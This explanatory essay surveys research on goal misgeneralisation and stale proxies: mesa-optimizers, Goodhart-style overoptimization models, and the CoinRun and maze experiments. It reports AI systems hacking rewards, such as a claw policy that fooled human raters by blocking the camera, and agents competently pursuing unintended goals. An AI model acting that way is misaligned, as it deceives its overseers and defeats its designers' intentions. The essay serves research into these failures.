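# Do more capable AI agents fail worse when a learned proxy goes stale?

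## What it means for a learned proxy to go stale

People at a weather station can't read the wind directly, so they use a gauge as a proxy, and for years the two agree. Then the gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. A clerk who copies the reading every hour goes from being the most accurate reporter in the office to the least accurate. A less diligent colleague, who guesses from the trees instead of checking the gauge, is now right more often. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a jammed gauge as an example for an AI system that answers questions about the weather. A fully capable system would disregard the reading and infer the wind from the other measurements, but a system that had only learned to repeat the gauge would keep reporting calm.

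Some AI safety researchers expect that the better a trained agent is at reaching its target, the worse it will do once that target is outdated.

An *agent* here is a program that takes actions in some environment, such as a game or a code repository. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. In *reinforcement learning*, developers write a *reward function* rather than the policy itself. The reward function gives a number for each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. After training ends, the policy runs without the reward function.

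The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, and experiments measure it with a *true reward*. A *proxy* is something measurable or learnable that tracks the intended goal in some range of situations. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations the agent was trained in and those it meets later. A learned proxy is *stale* when it tracked the intended goal during training but no longer does after such a shift.

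*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. When the agent is moved to mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, as the designers wanted. It may instead go to the red objects just as reliably. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one after a distribution shift, even though the training reward was correct. Or the agent may bump into walls and reach nothing in particular. This is a *capability failure*, in which the agent loses competence and pursues no goal effectively.

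Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other objective. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its policy is optimal for U in the training situations but, in the new situations, is optimal for Ũ and scores far below the best achievable on U. Their lemma shows that training can produce such an agent whenever U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in every training situation, because rewards in those situations then can't distinguish the two objectives. A training method that does not distinguish between equally good agents may therefore return the wrong one, though the lemma does not establish how likely that is.

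Real agents hardly ever act optimally, so experimenters need a looser test for goals. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. In their account, the failure requires training varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, a proxy that roughly tracks the reward in training, and new situations where the two diverge. They regard the first two conditions as easy to meet, since nearly every practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The outcome then depends mostly on the learning system's *inductive bias*, meaning which of several equally rewarded goals it tends to learn. A proxy has an advantage if it is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or present at many steps where the true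 reward is rare.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Stale proxies are easy to confuse with badly written rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward *misspecified* to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences, and defines *reward hacking* as scoring well by exploiting the mismatch. It cites a policy that was trained on human ratings to grab a ball with a claw. The policy put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters, so they rewarded it.

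The claw went wrong without any change in its environment, because the raters were already rewarding the wrong thing during training. In the red-door maze, the reward was only ever given for doors. A second camera might well fix the problem with the claw, but no improvement to the reward helps in the maze as long as every training door is red, so the designers have to change some of the mazes. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the reward and the designers' intention *outer alignment*, and the match between the learned goal and the reward *inner alignment*. A stale proxy is a problem of inner alignment.

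The distinction between a stale proxy and a misspecified reward is less clear when the reward is right in training but would be wrong elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right in training. The agent may have learned to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. These differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that predicts the verdict has a stale proxy, because the training reward contained no error. If the developers then trained it with the engineer's labels on code with such faults, the reward itself would be misspecified.

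### What "more capable" can mean

*Execution skill* is how reliably an agent reaches whatever it is aiming at. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. If the reward predictor has a systematic bias, predicting outcomes more accurately makes the agent better at reaching the wrong ones. The same improvement would normally reduce capability failures. Making an agent a better planner after it fails in a new setting may therefore help or harm, depending on whether the failure came from poor execution or a biased reward predictor.

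*Search pressure* is how many options an agent or its trainers compare, or how far they push a policy, to raise the proxy score. It differs from skill at carrying out a plan. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose learned target is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, the robot cleans well. A robot that considers few options may never leave the floor, but one that considers many is more likely to discover the soil in a potted plant. They also describe agents that behave well only because they have not yet found a more complicated strategy that would serve their target better.

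*Goal learning* is how well training leads an agent to the intended goal rather than a proxy. Better goal learning should help. Koch and colleagues suggest that where the true reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be less prone to misgeneralise because it can model that reward better. Hubinger and colleagues call large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" because a larger model can represent the training objective more faithfully but is also more likely to become a goal-directed searcher. They also expect agents to tend to become competent at pursuing proxies first, since pursuing the true objective requires everything that pursuing the proxies does, plus a model of how the proxies relate to that objective. Alignment with the objective may or may not follow.

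Model size and training time are easy to vary but are only rough stand-ins for capability. A larger network or a longer training run may steer better, search more widely and learn the intended goal more often, all at once. If a large model does better after a shift, the reason may be that it learned a proxy less often, even if it pursues a stale proxy as effectively as the claim predicts when it has learned one. The strict form of the claim compares agents that have the same learned goal but differ in skill or search.

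"Does worse" can mean having a lower *level*, which is an agent's true score after the shift, or a larger *drop*, which is its true score before the shift minus that level. If a strong agent falls from 90 to 40 and a weak one from 50 to 35, the strong agent has the larger drop, 50 against 15, but still has the higher level. A lower level for stronger agents would be more alarming than a larger drop, because the weaker agent would then have been the better one to deploy.

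### Where the claim comes from

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a narrower kind of system than the definitions above require. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches the possible settings of a network's weights. They worried that the network it finds might also be an optimizer, with an internal objective that no programmer wrote. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Because it computes its actions directly from its internal objective, they expected it to keep optimizing for that objective after a distribution shift: "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." They acknowledged that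 much of this was conjecture. They assumed that internal search produces coherent goals but said the assumption needed more work, and they judged that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous optimizers.

Two years later, Koch and colleagues dropped the requirement of an internal search and looked only at behaviour. In an early version of the paper now cited under Langosco's name, they report game-playing agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal after their environment changes, including the much-cited agent in the platform game CoinRun. They argue that incompetence limits the harm an agent can do, because the worst case is an accident, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. An agent with a wrong objective, they argue, can do arbitrarily badly by the true reward and "becomes more dangerous the more capable it is."

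They offer that sentence as a reason to study the problem, but their CoinRun comparison does not test it. The experiment varies how diverse the agents' training levels were and does not set out to vary their skill. The contrast with accidents is also weaker than it sounds, since a car that fails to brake can kill. Incompetence tends to rule out a long run of well-chosen steps towards a bad outcome.

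### The comparison with human evolution

Both papers illustrate the idea with human beings. Natural selection roughly favours organisms by their *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is about how many copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives. Few people want that, but they do want food, friendship and love, which went along with fitness in the environment of early humans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest why selection would favour such proxies. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. Now that the environment has changed, a drive to eat high-calorie food often leads to obesity, and some people decide to have no children.

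Capability matters to the comparison because people caused much of the change in their environment themselves. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews the version of this argument given by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early writers on AI risk. In their version, early humans had no ice cream, video games or hormonal birth control. Human ingenuity produced them, and it carried over to the new conditions far better than any tendency to leave descendants did. But the same ingenuity also helped humans become very numerous, so they are a doubtful example of reproductive success falling. Hubinger and colleagues themselves did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, though they called it evocative and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist.

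The best-known objection to the human case comes from Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the conjecture that AI systems will suddenly become much more general and that methods for keeping them aligned will fail at the same time. Pope's point about goals does not depend on that conjecture. A stale proxy requires one trained system that moves from environment A to environment B. He argues that humans do not meet this condition, because evolution shapes a learning process and each brain then learns afresh over a lifetime. By his rough count, a brain makes 1.2 billion updates in the twenty years of a generation, before selection adjusts the genes by one small step. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are different training runs on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently. Developers do not train AI systems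 through this kind of two-level process, so he concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect extreme misgeneralisation between training and deployment.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that the correction is hardly comforting. If what a creature ends up wanting depends so heavily on the details of its training, the same should hold for AI systems, and developers keep training new and more capable ones on new data with new techniques. He also argues that people would have taken it as good news about AI if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, so the opposite outcome must be at least some bad news. Pope replies in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that evidence from evolution carries over to AI training only through causes that play the same role in both. Suppose that learning agents simply do what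 their training rewards. That assumption is benign for AI, but it still predicts a wide gap between ancestral and modern human behaviour, because humans have two levels of learning and their upbringing has changed. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether AI training goes wrong.

Pope has the stronger argument on the narrow question of stale proxies. A modern adult who likes ice cream grew up with it, but the agent in the red-door maze never saw a blue door. Mowshowitz's reply raises a fair but separate worry about what to expect from repeated retraining. Byrnes, who is more pessimistic about AI than Pope, also grants that evolution is not a great analogy. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises his alternative as an intelligent designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. This shifts the focus from evolution to supervision, and to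 how long a learner goes without meaningful feedback.

None of this affects the maze example, which doesn't rely on biology. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, argues that researchers can now train systems and observe how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that even poor evidence of this kind is worth more than the analogy to evolution.

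## Why a stronger optimizer might do worse after a change, and when it would not

A small calculation gives an exact comparison of strong and weak agents. The numbers are only illustrative, but developers do sometimes choose among a language model's answers this way.

### Picking the best of n options

An agent gives each of n options a proxy score and picks the one that scores highest. A larger n means more search pressure. Across the options, the proxy score P and the true value V each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the correlation between them is r. A random option is therefore worth 0 on average.

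If P and V are jointly normal, then V = rP + √(1 − r²)·E, where E is a standard normal error independent of P. The agent chooses using only P, so E still averages 0 for the chosen option. That option's proxy score averages m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so its expected true score is r·m(n).

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses the same set-up, in which a selector takes the top-scoring of several candidates whose scores and true values are jointly normal. Its proof gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) on m(n), the expected top score among n candidates, measured in standard deviations above the mean. This means m(n) grows slowly with more search. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so it only about doubles between 10 and 1,000 candidates.

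Suppose r is 0.9 during training and falls when the environment changes. The level after the change is r·m(n) with the new r, and the drop is (0.9 − r)·m(n). The table gives both, with the drop in brackets.

| Options compared (n) | True score before, r = 0.9 | After, r = 0.3 | After, r = 0 | After, r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.46 (0.92) | 0 (1.38) | −0.46 (1.85) |
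| 100 | 2.26 | 0.75 (1.50) | 0 (2.26) | −0.75 (3.01) |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 0.97 (1.94) | 0 (2.92) | −0.97 (3.89) |

(The drops come from unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded scores would give.)

The drop in score grows with n whichever correlation the change leaves behind, as expected, because an agent that gained more from the proxy has more to lose. When r falls to 0.3, every agent keeps a third of its former score. The score after the change still rises with n at r = 0.3, stays at zero when r is 0, and falls with n only when r is negative.

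The claim is a reason to prefer a weaker agent only if the stronger agent performs worse than the weaker one after the change. In this model, that happens only if high proxy scores become a sign of bad options, and it is not enough for the proxy to become useless. A larger drop still matters because anyone who relies on an agent's old score will overestimate a strong agent by more than a weak one.

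The example of the clerk with the jammed gauge does not really compare skill, though it looks like a case of a falling level. The less diligent colleague did better by looking at the trees, a different proxy from the gauge. If both had relied on the gauge, diligence would have made little difference.

Execution skill affects the expected true score in much the same way as search. Suppose the agent succeeds in taking its chosen option with probability p and otherwise ends up with a random one. Its expected true score is then p·r·m(n), so more skill lowers the score only if r is negative. This model fits the planner with a biased reward predictor that Ngo and colleagues describe, since predicting outcomes better raises p without changing r.

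The stronger agent can still be better on average even if the proxy reverses. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's decisions come after a change to r = −0.3, and the rest come before it, when r = 0.9. The average score is then (0.9 − 1.2q)·m(n), so the stronger agent does better on average if fewer than three quarters of the decisions come after the change. A designer who worries about the worst decisions, or about irreversible harm, may reasonably choose the weaker agent at a much smaller q.

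### Errors among the highest scores

In the normal model, the expected true value of an option with proxy score s is r·s, a straight line. *Whether or Where?* (2026) allows a curve of any shape. The average result of picking the option with the highest proxy score out of n depends on the proxy only through the expected true value at each rank of proxy score. A weak search mostly lands in the middle ranks, and a strong one lands near the top. A proxy that is good over most of its range can therefore still give a strong search poor results if it fails near the top.

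In a second made-up case, one option in a hundred becomes a trap after the change, with a proxy score of 5 and a true value of −5. Among the other options, proxy score and true value keep their correlation of 0.9. An agent that compares 10 options seldom meets a trap and averages a true value of about 0.77, which is lower than its old 1.38 but still well above zero. With 100 options, the agent meets at least one trap 63% of the time and averages −2.34. With 1,000, it almost always takes a trap and averages −5. Yet the correlation over all options, including traps, is still about 0.52. A positive correlation therefore guarantees that average true value rises with the number of options compared in the normal model, but not in general, and a test with an agent that compares few options could easily miss the problem.

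Extreme scores can mislead even without traps. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true value plus an error, U = V + X, and show that the effect of strong optimization depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary.

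In one of their models, an agent accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and the true value V is independent of the proxy's error X. If X is sufficiently heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores then come almost entirely from large errors. If instead the tail of X is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

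In this model, heavy tails make strong search useless but not harmful. With independent errors, a higher true value always makes an option more likely to pass the threshold, so the accepted options are never worse on average than random ones. As search gets stronger, their average true value can rise at first and then fall back towards zero, but not below it. An agent that searches moderately may beat one that searches very hard, which still does about as well as an agent that doesn't search at all.

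Kwa and colleagues mainly study a standard safeguard for language models. Developers often train a model on a reward learned from human judgements and add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then no matter how high the target reward or how small the divergence limit, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit.

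Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, but it raises the combined probability of outputs that score above some very high threshold t to roughly c/t. Those outputs score at least t each, so together they add about c to the average reward. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero. If true utility is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than under the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies of this kind exist, but they think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to find policies whose divergence grows along with the reward.

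The assumption of independent errors matters more than it seems to. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the true value V is standard normal and the proxy is right on average at every value of V. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre options, those with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then come from mediocre options with large positive errors, so the expected true value stops growing, although nothing in the example has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the mediocre options closest to V = 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, so the limit is 1.

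Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models. Most of the samples looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. In other experiments, the true score fell when developers optimized hard against a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest this likely happens because the learned reward's error depends on the true value.

### When the proxy leaves something out

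Competition for resources is one source of such dependence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which a designer values, and a constraint that limits how much of them the world can hold at once. The agent's proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the agent can raise those by taking resources from the others.

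Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of these four amounts. Their squares can't total more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

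Under the constraint, an equal division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The division that maximizes the proxy gives about 7.07 each to revenue and engagement and nothing to diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. A system that started from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being can easily end up with a lower total than it started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the agent could give up a little of it to gain more of something in the proxy. The minimum may still be tolerable.

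Under their main theorem, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Formally, the first condition is that for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is *compact* (closed and bounded). Compactness is also necessary to guarantee this result. It holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses, under some conditions on the form of the utility and constraint functions.

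Here true utility itself falls. A weak optimizer may stop while true utility is still rising, while a strong one continues past the peak. The theorem doesn't depend on how the optimizer works, but it assumes that the optimizer eventually gets as much proxy utility as the world allows. It doesn't cover a system that stops early or one that can't draw resources away from what its designer left out of the proxy.

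In this model, a capable agent can make its own proxy stale without any outside event. In the content example, revenue is worth pursuing at first because the system has neglected it. After the system has pursued it for long enough, more revenue is no longer worth what the system gives up to get it. The argument therefore applies more broadly than the red-door maze, where someone has to move the agent to new surroundings.

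The same paper also describes two ways to avoid this problem. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy are true gains, but this is hard because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The designer can also keep updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the agent never wastes resources, the most important attributes matter clearly more than the rest, and the agent doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. So in this setting, part of the danger comes from how fast the agent acts relative to its supervisors.

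### Walls in the space of policies

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to derive a similar rise and fall in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point given by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In environments with finitely many states and actions, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the farther a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree.

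Suppose a walker's true goal is to get as far north as possible, but the walker follows a compass that points 60 degrees east of north. In an open field the compass still helps, because every 10 metres walked gains 5 metres to the north. Then the walker meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to make further progress by the compass is to follow the wall south-east, which loses about 7 metres to the north for every 10 walked. If the compass were only 20 degrees off, the walker would follow the wall north-west and gain about 7 metres instead.

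The environment's rules limit which combinations of behaviour are possible. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and training starts away from these limits, moving in the proxy's direction must raise the true reward at first. When training reaches a limit, it has to change direction, and the true reward may start to fall. The same can happen at each further limit. A smaller angle reduces this risk but does not remove it.

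To see how often this happens, they generated grids, cliff-walking tasks, random environments and branching trees, with randomly sampled rewards. In each run they created ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward and varied how strongly the policy optimized each one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. They call the size of this fall the "normalised drop height". It compares moderate with full optimization of the same proxy, so it measures a fall in level, not a drop as defined above.

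The level fell in a fifth of cases, so a fall isn't a fluke, but stronger optimization usually did no such harm. The figure depends heavily on how the rewards were sampled, and it is not an estimate for trained agents in general. Their proxies may be much closer to the true reward than random ones, or wrong in more systematic ways.

Their remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy early. If the designers know an upper limit on the angle, they can compute the point at which some candidate for the true reward within that limit might begin to fall. Before that point, the proxy improves so quickly as the policy moves that every candidate must be improving too. Stopping there prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the method guards against a fall in every candidate when only one is the true reward.

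### Catastrophe from competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimizing a flawed objective ends in disaster. It studies what it calls *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome and ignore how the agent got there.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, which they place between two values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward that an *uninformed policy* can earn. Such a policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward, like a neural network with random weights. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximizes an *uninformed reward function*, which is just as arbitrary. The researchers have in mind cases where the primordial value is close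 to zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

They illustrate the gap with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by a random network falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of what its cameras see would do everything in its power to produce the images that score highest, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. Random behaviour is harmless in comparison because rearranging the world takes a long series of well-chosen actions.

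Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. The safety threshold can't lie above the contemporary value, so the best uninformed policy can never be catastrophic. The conclusion also assumes a wide gap between the threshold and that value. This is plausible for a robot on a floor or a software agent whose random edits nobody would accept, but much less so for a car already moving at speed, where random steering can kill within seconds.

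Their first theorem concerns a fully capable agent, one that knows the environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. If this agent performs at or above the safety threshold, then the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · D(T, b)

bits of information about the true reward. T is the safety threshold. The number b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that comes with it. D(T, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability b, and it grows as b approaches zero. Finally, a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming at one particular outcome could bring it about.

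The factor 1/a arises because the designers choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will allow. Ranking one safe outcome first doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, because the agent will then pursue the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. The proxy therefore has to rank safe outcomes first in a great many circumstances.

The theorem also needs several conditions:

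- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about its neighbours.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes the environment makes possible.
- Beyond what the true reward itself reveals, the proxy contains no information about the environment.

How demanding the bound is depends on the values used. With T = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger amounts with the example of a coding agent that runs a company's software, where a single outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs. They suppose that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these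 guesses, which the theorem does not independently support.

Human preferences surely carry over between similar outcomes, and a second theorem partly allows for this. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with identical rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may help little, since similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Their calculation assumes that either every outcome in a group is reachable or none is, which they acknowledge is extreme. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

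Their third result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", explains why limited capability can be best. The agent again maximizes the proxy, but with a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some strength of optimization together beat the contemporary value. Optimizing slightly takes advantage of what little the proxy gets right, but optimizing fully ends in catastrophe under the conditions of the first theorem. For a similar reason, the agent that compared 10 options in the example with traps did better than the agents that compared 1 or 100.

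The result does not show whether a given proxy has that useful middle, where it lies, or whether the benefit is large.

### The goal may not stay fixed

All of these models hold the agent's goal fixed while capability rises. In the table, r stays the same as n grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent optimizes harder over the same list of attributes, and the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' account doesn't shrink during training. This is reasonable when a designer writes the reward once and never changes it. But when the proxy is learned, a larger network, more varied data or a longer training run could improve goal learning as well as capability, and so raise r, narrow the angle or add omitted attributes.

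As a last variation on the table, suppose that an agent has learned the intended goal well enough to keep r = 0.9 after the change with probability w, and otherwise has a stale proxy with r = −0.3. Its expected level is (1.2w − 0.3)·m(n). A weak agent with n = 10 and w = 0.2 averages about −0.09. A strong agent with n = 1,000 and w = 0.6 averages about 1.36, so it is the better choice. But if the strong agent has the stale proxy, its expected level is −0.97, against −0.46 for a weak agent with the same proxy. Failures can become rarer but individually worse, so an average over all agents can't test the strict form of the claim.

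How much goal learning improves with capability is an empirical question, and experiments with larger image and language models and with coding agents provide direct evidence. There is some reason to doubt that it improves automatically. If every door in training is red, the rewards give a better learner no extra evidence about whether doors or redness matter. It may still do better if it has learned elsewhere what mazes are usually for, or if larger networks happen to favour the intended goal.

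The objection is much weaker once training has ended. A developer can take a finished model and a fixed scoring rule and have the system compare 1,000 answers instead of 10. This adds search pressure without any further goal learning, which is very close to the situation in the table.

It is less clear whether the more general theorems apply to a finished model. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen weights. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimize an objective, though it may behave as if it did, and they leave open when such a system is safe. The agents most likely to carry a stale proxy are of this kind. The danger the theorems describe arises for these agents if the trained policy pursues its proxy across new situations, which only experiments can establish.

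## CoinRun and the maze: agents that keep going to the old place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiments in which trained agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The experiments used Procgen, a collection of simple arcade games with randomly generated levels. Because each level has a different layout, an agent can't master a game by memorising moves and has to learn skills that carry over. Langosco and colleagues changed a single feature of the levels between training and testing.

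### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It sees only the pixels on the screen. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, and nothing else earns any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

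The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so the reward had never distinguished going right from reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

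An agent that just runs right will hit some coins by accident, so counting coins is not enough to show what it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat. An independent replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this influence is very small. It used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and the average reward over ten seeds was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

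Armstrong and colleagues compared their trained agent with a simple script that chooses at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the script in 55.50%. They think the agent's small lead plausibly comes from its ability to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. Their paper also proposes a remedy that belongs to the company of two of its authors, which gives them an interest in showing that the ordinary agent fails. However, their result for that agent agrees with the replication by Shah and colleagues.

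A small change to the training levels removes much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it to the end far less often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. So the networks could recognise the coin and learn to seek it, but the original levels had never rewarded them for doing so. The remedy only works if the designers guess beforehand that the coin's position will change.

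### The cheese in the corner

The first of two maze experiments repeats this design in two dimensions. A mouse had to find a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere inside a square region at the corner, and widened that region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an imperfect guide during training. The researchers found this somewhat surprising.

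CoinRun agents needed much less variety than maze agents. A likely reason is that an agent running right can jump over a coin placed slightly before the end and get no reward, so following the proxy can fail even when the coin has moved only a little. In the maze, heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so it can learn to go to the corner first and search from there. If this is right, the number of unusual training examples matters less than how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy on them.

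The mouse also does not always go to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

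The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer to the fork and to the corner, and a simple statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. A mouse that planned the shortest route would care only about the steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that the agent pursues cheese when it looks close on the screen. The agents trained with a region of size 1 or 2 never went after cheese outside the corner area.

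### The yellow gem and the red line

In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position gave no clue to the reward. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

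Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and found that the networks' apparent preference for colour over shape had a more accidental cause. They first noticed that the original game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, used small mazes and removed the dead ends. Most of the 100 agents they trained with different seeds still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

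Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from either of those grids alone. A green line looks just like the old target to an agent that relies on the green grid, while an agent that relies on the red grid hardly sees it and goes for the gem. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one and half preferred the green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, which was less than the researchers had expected.

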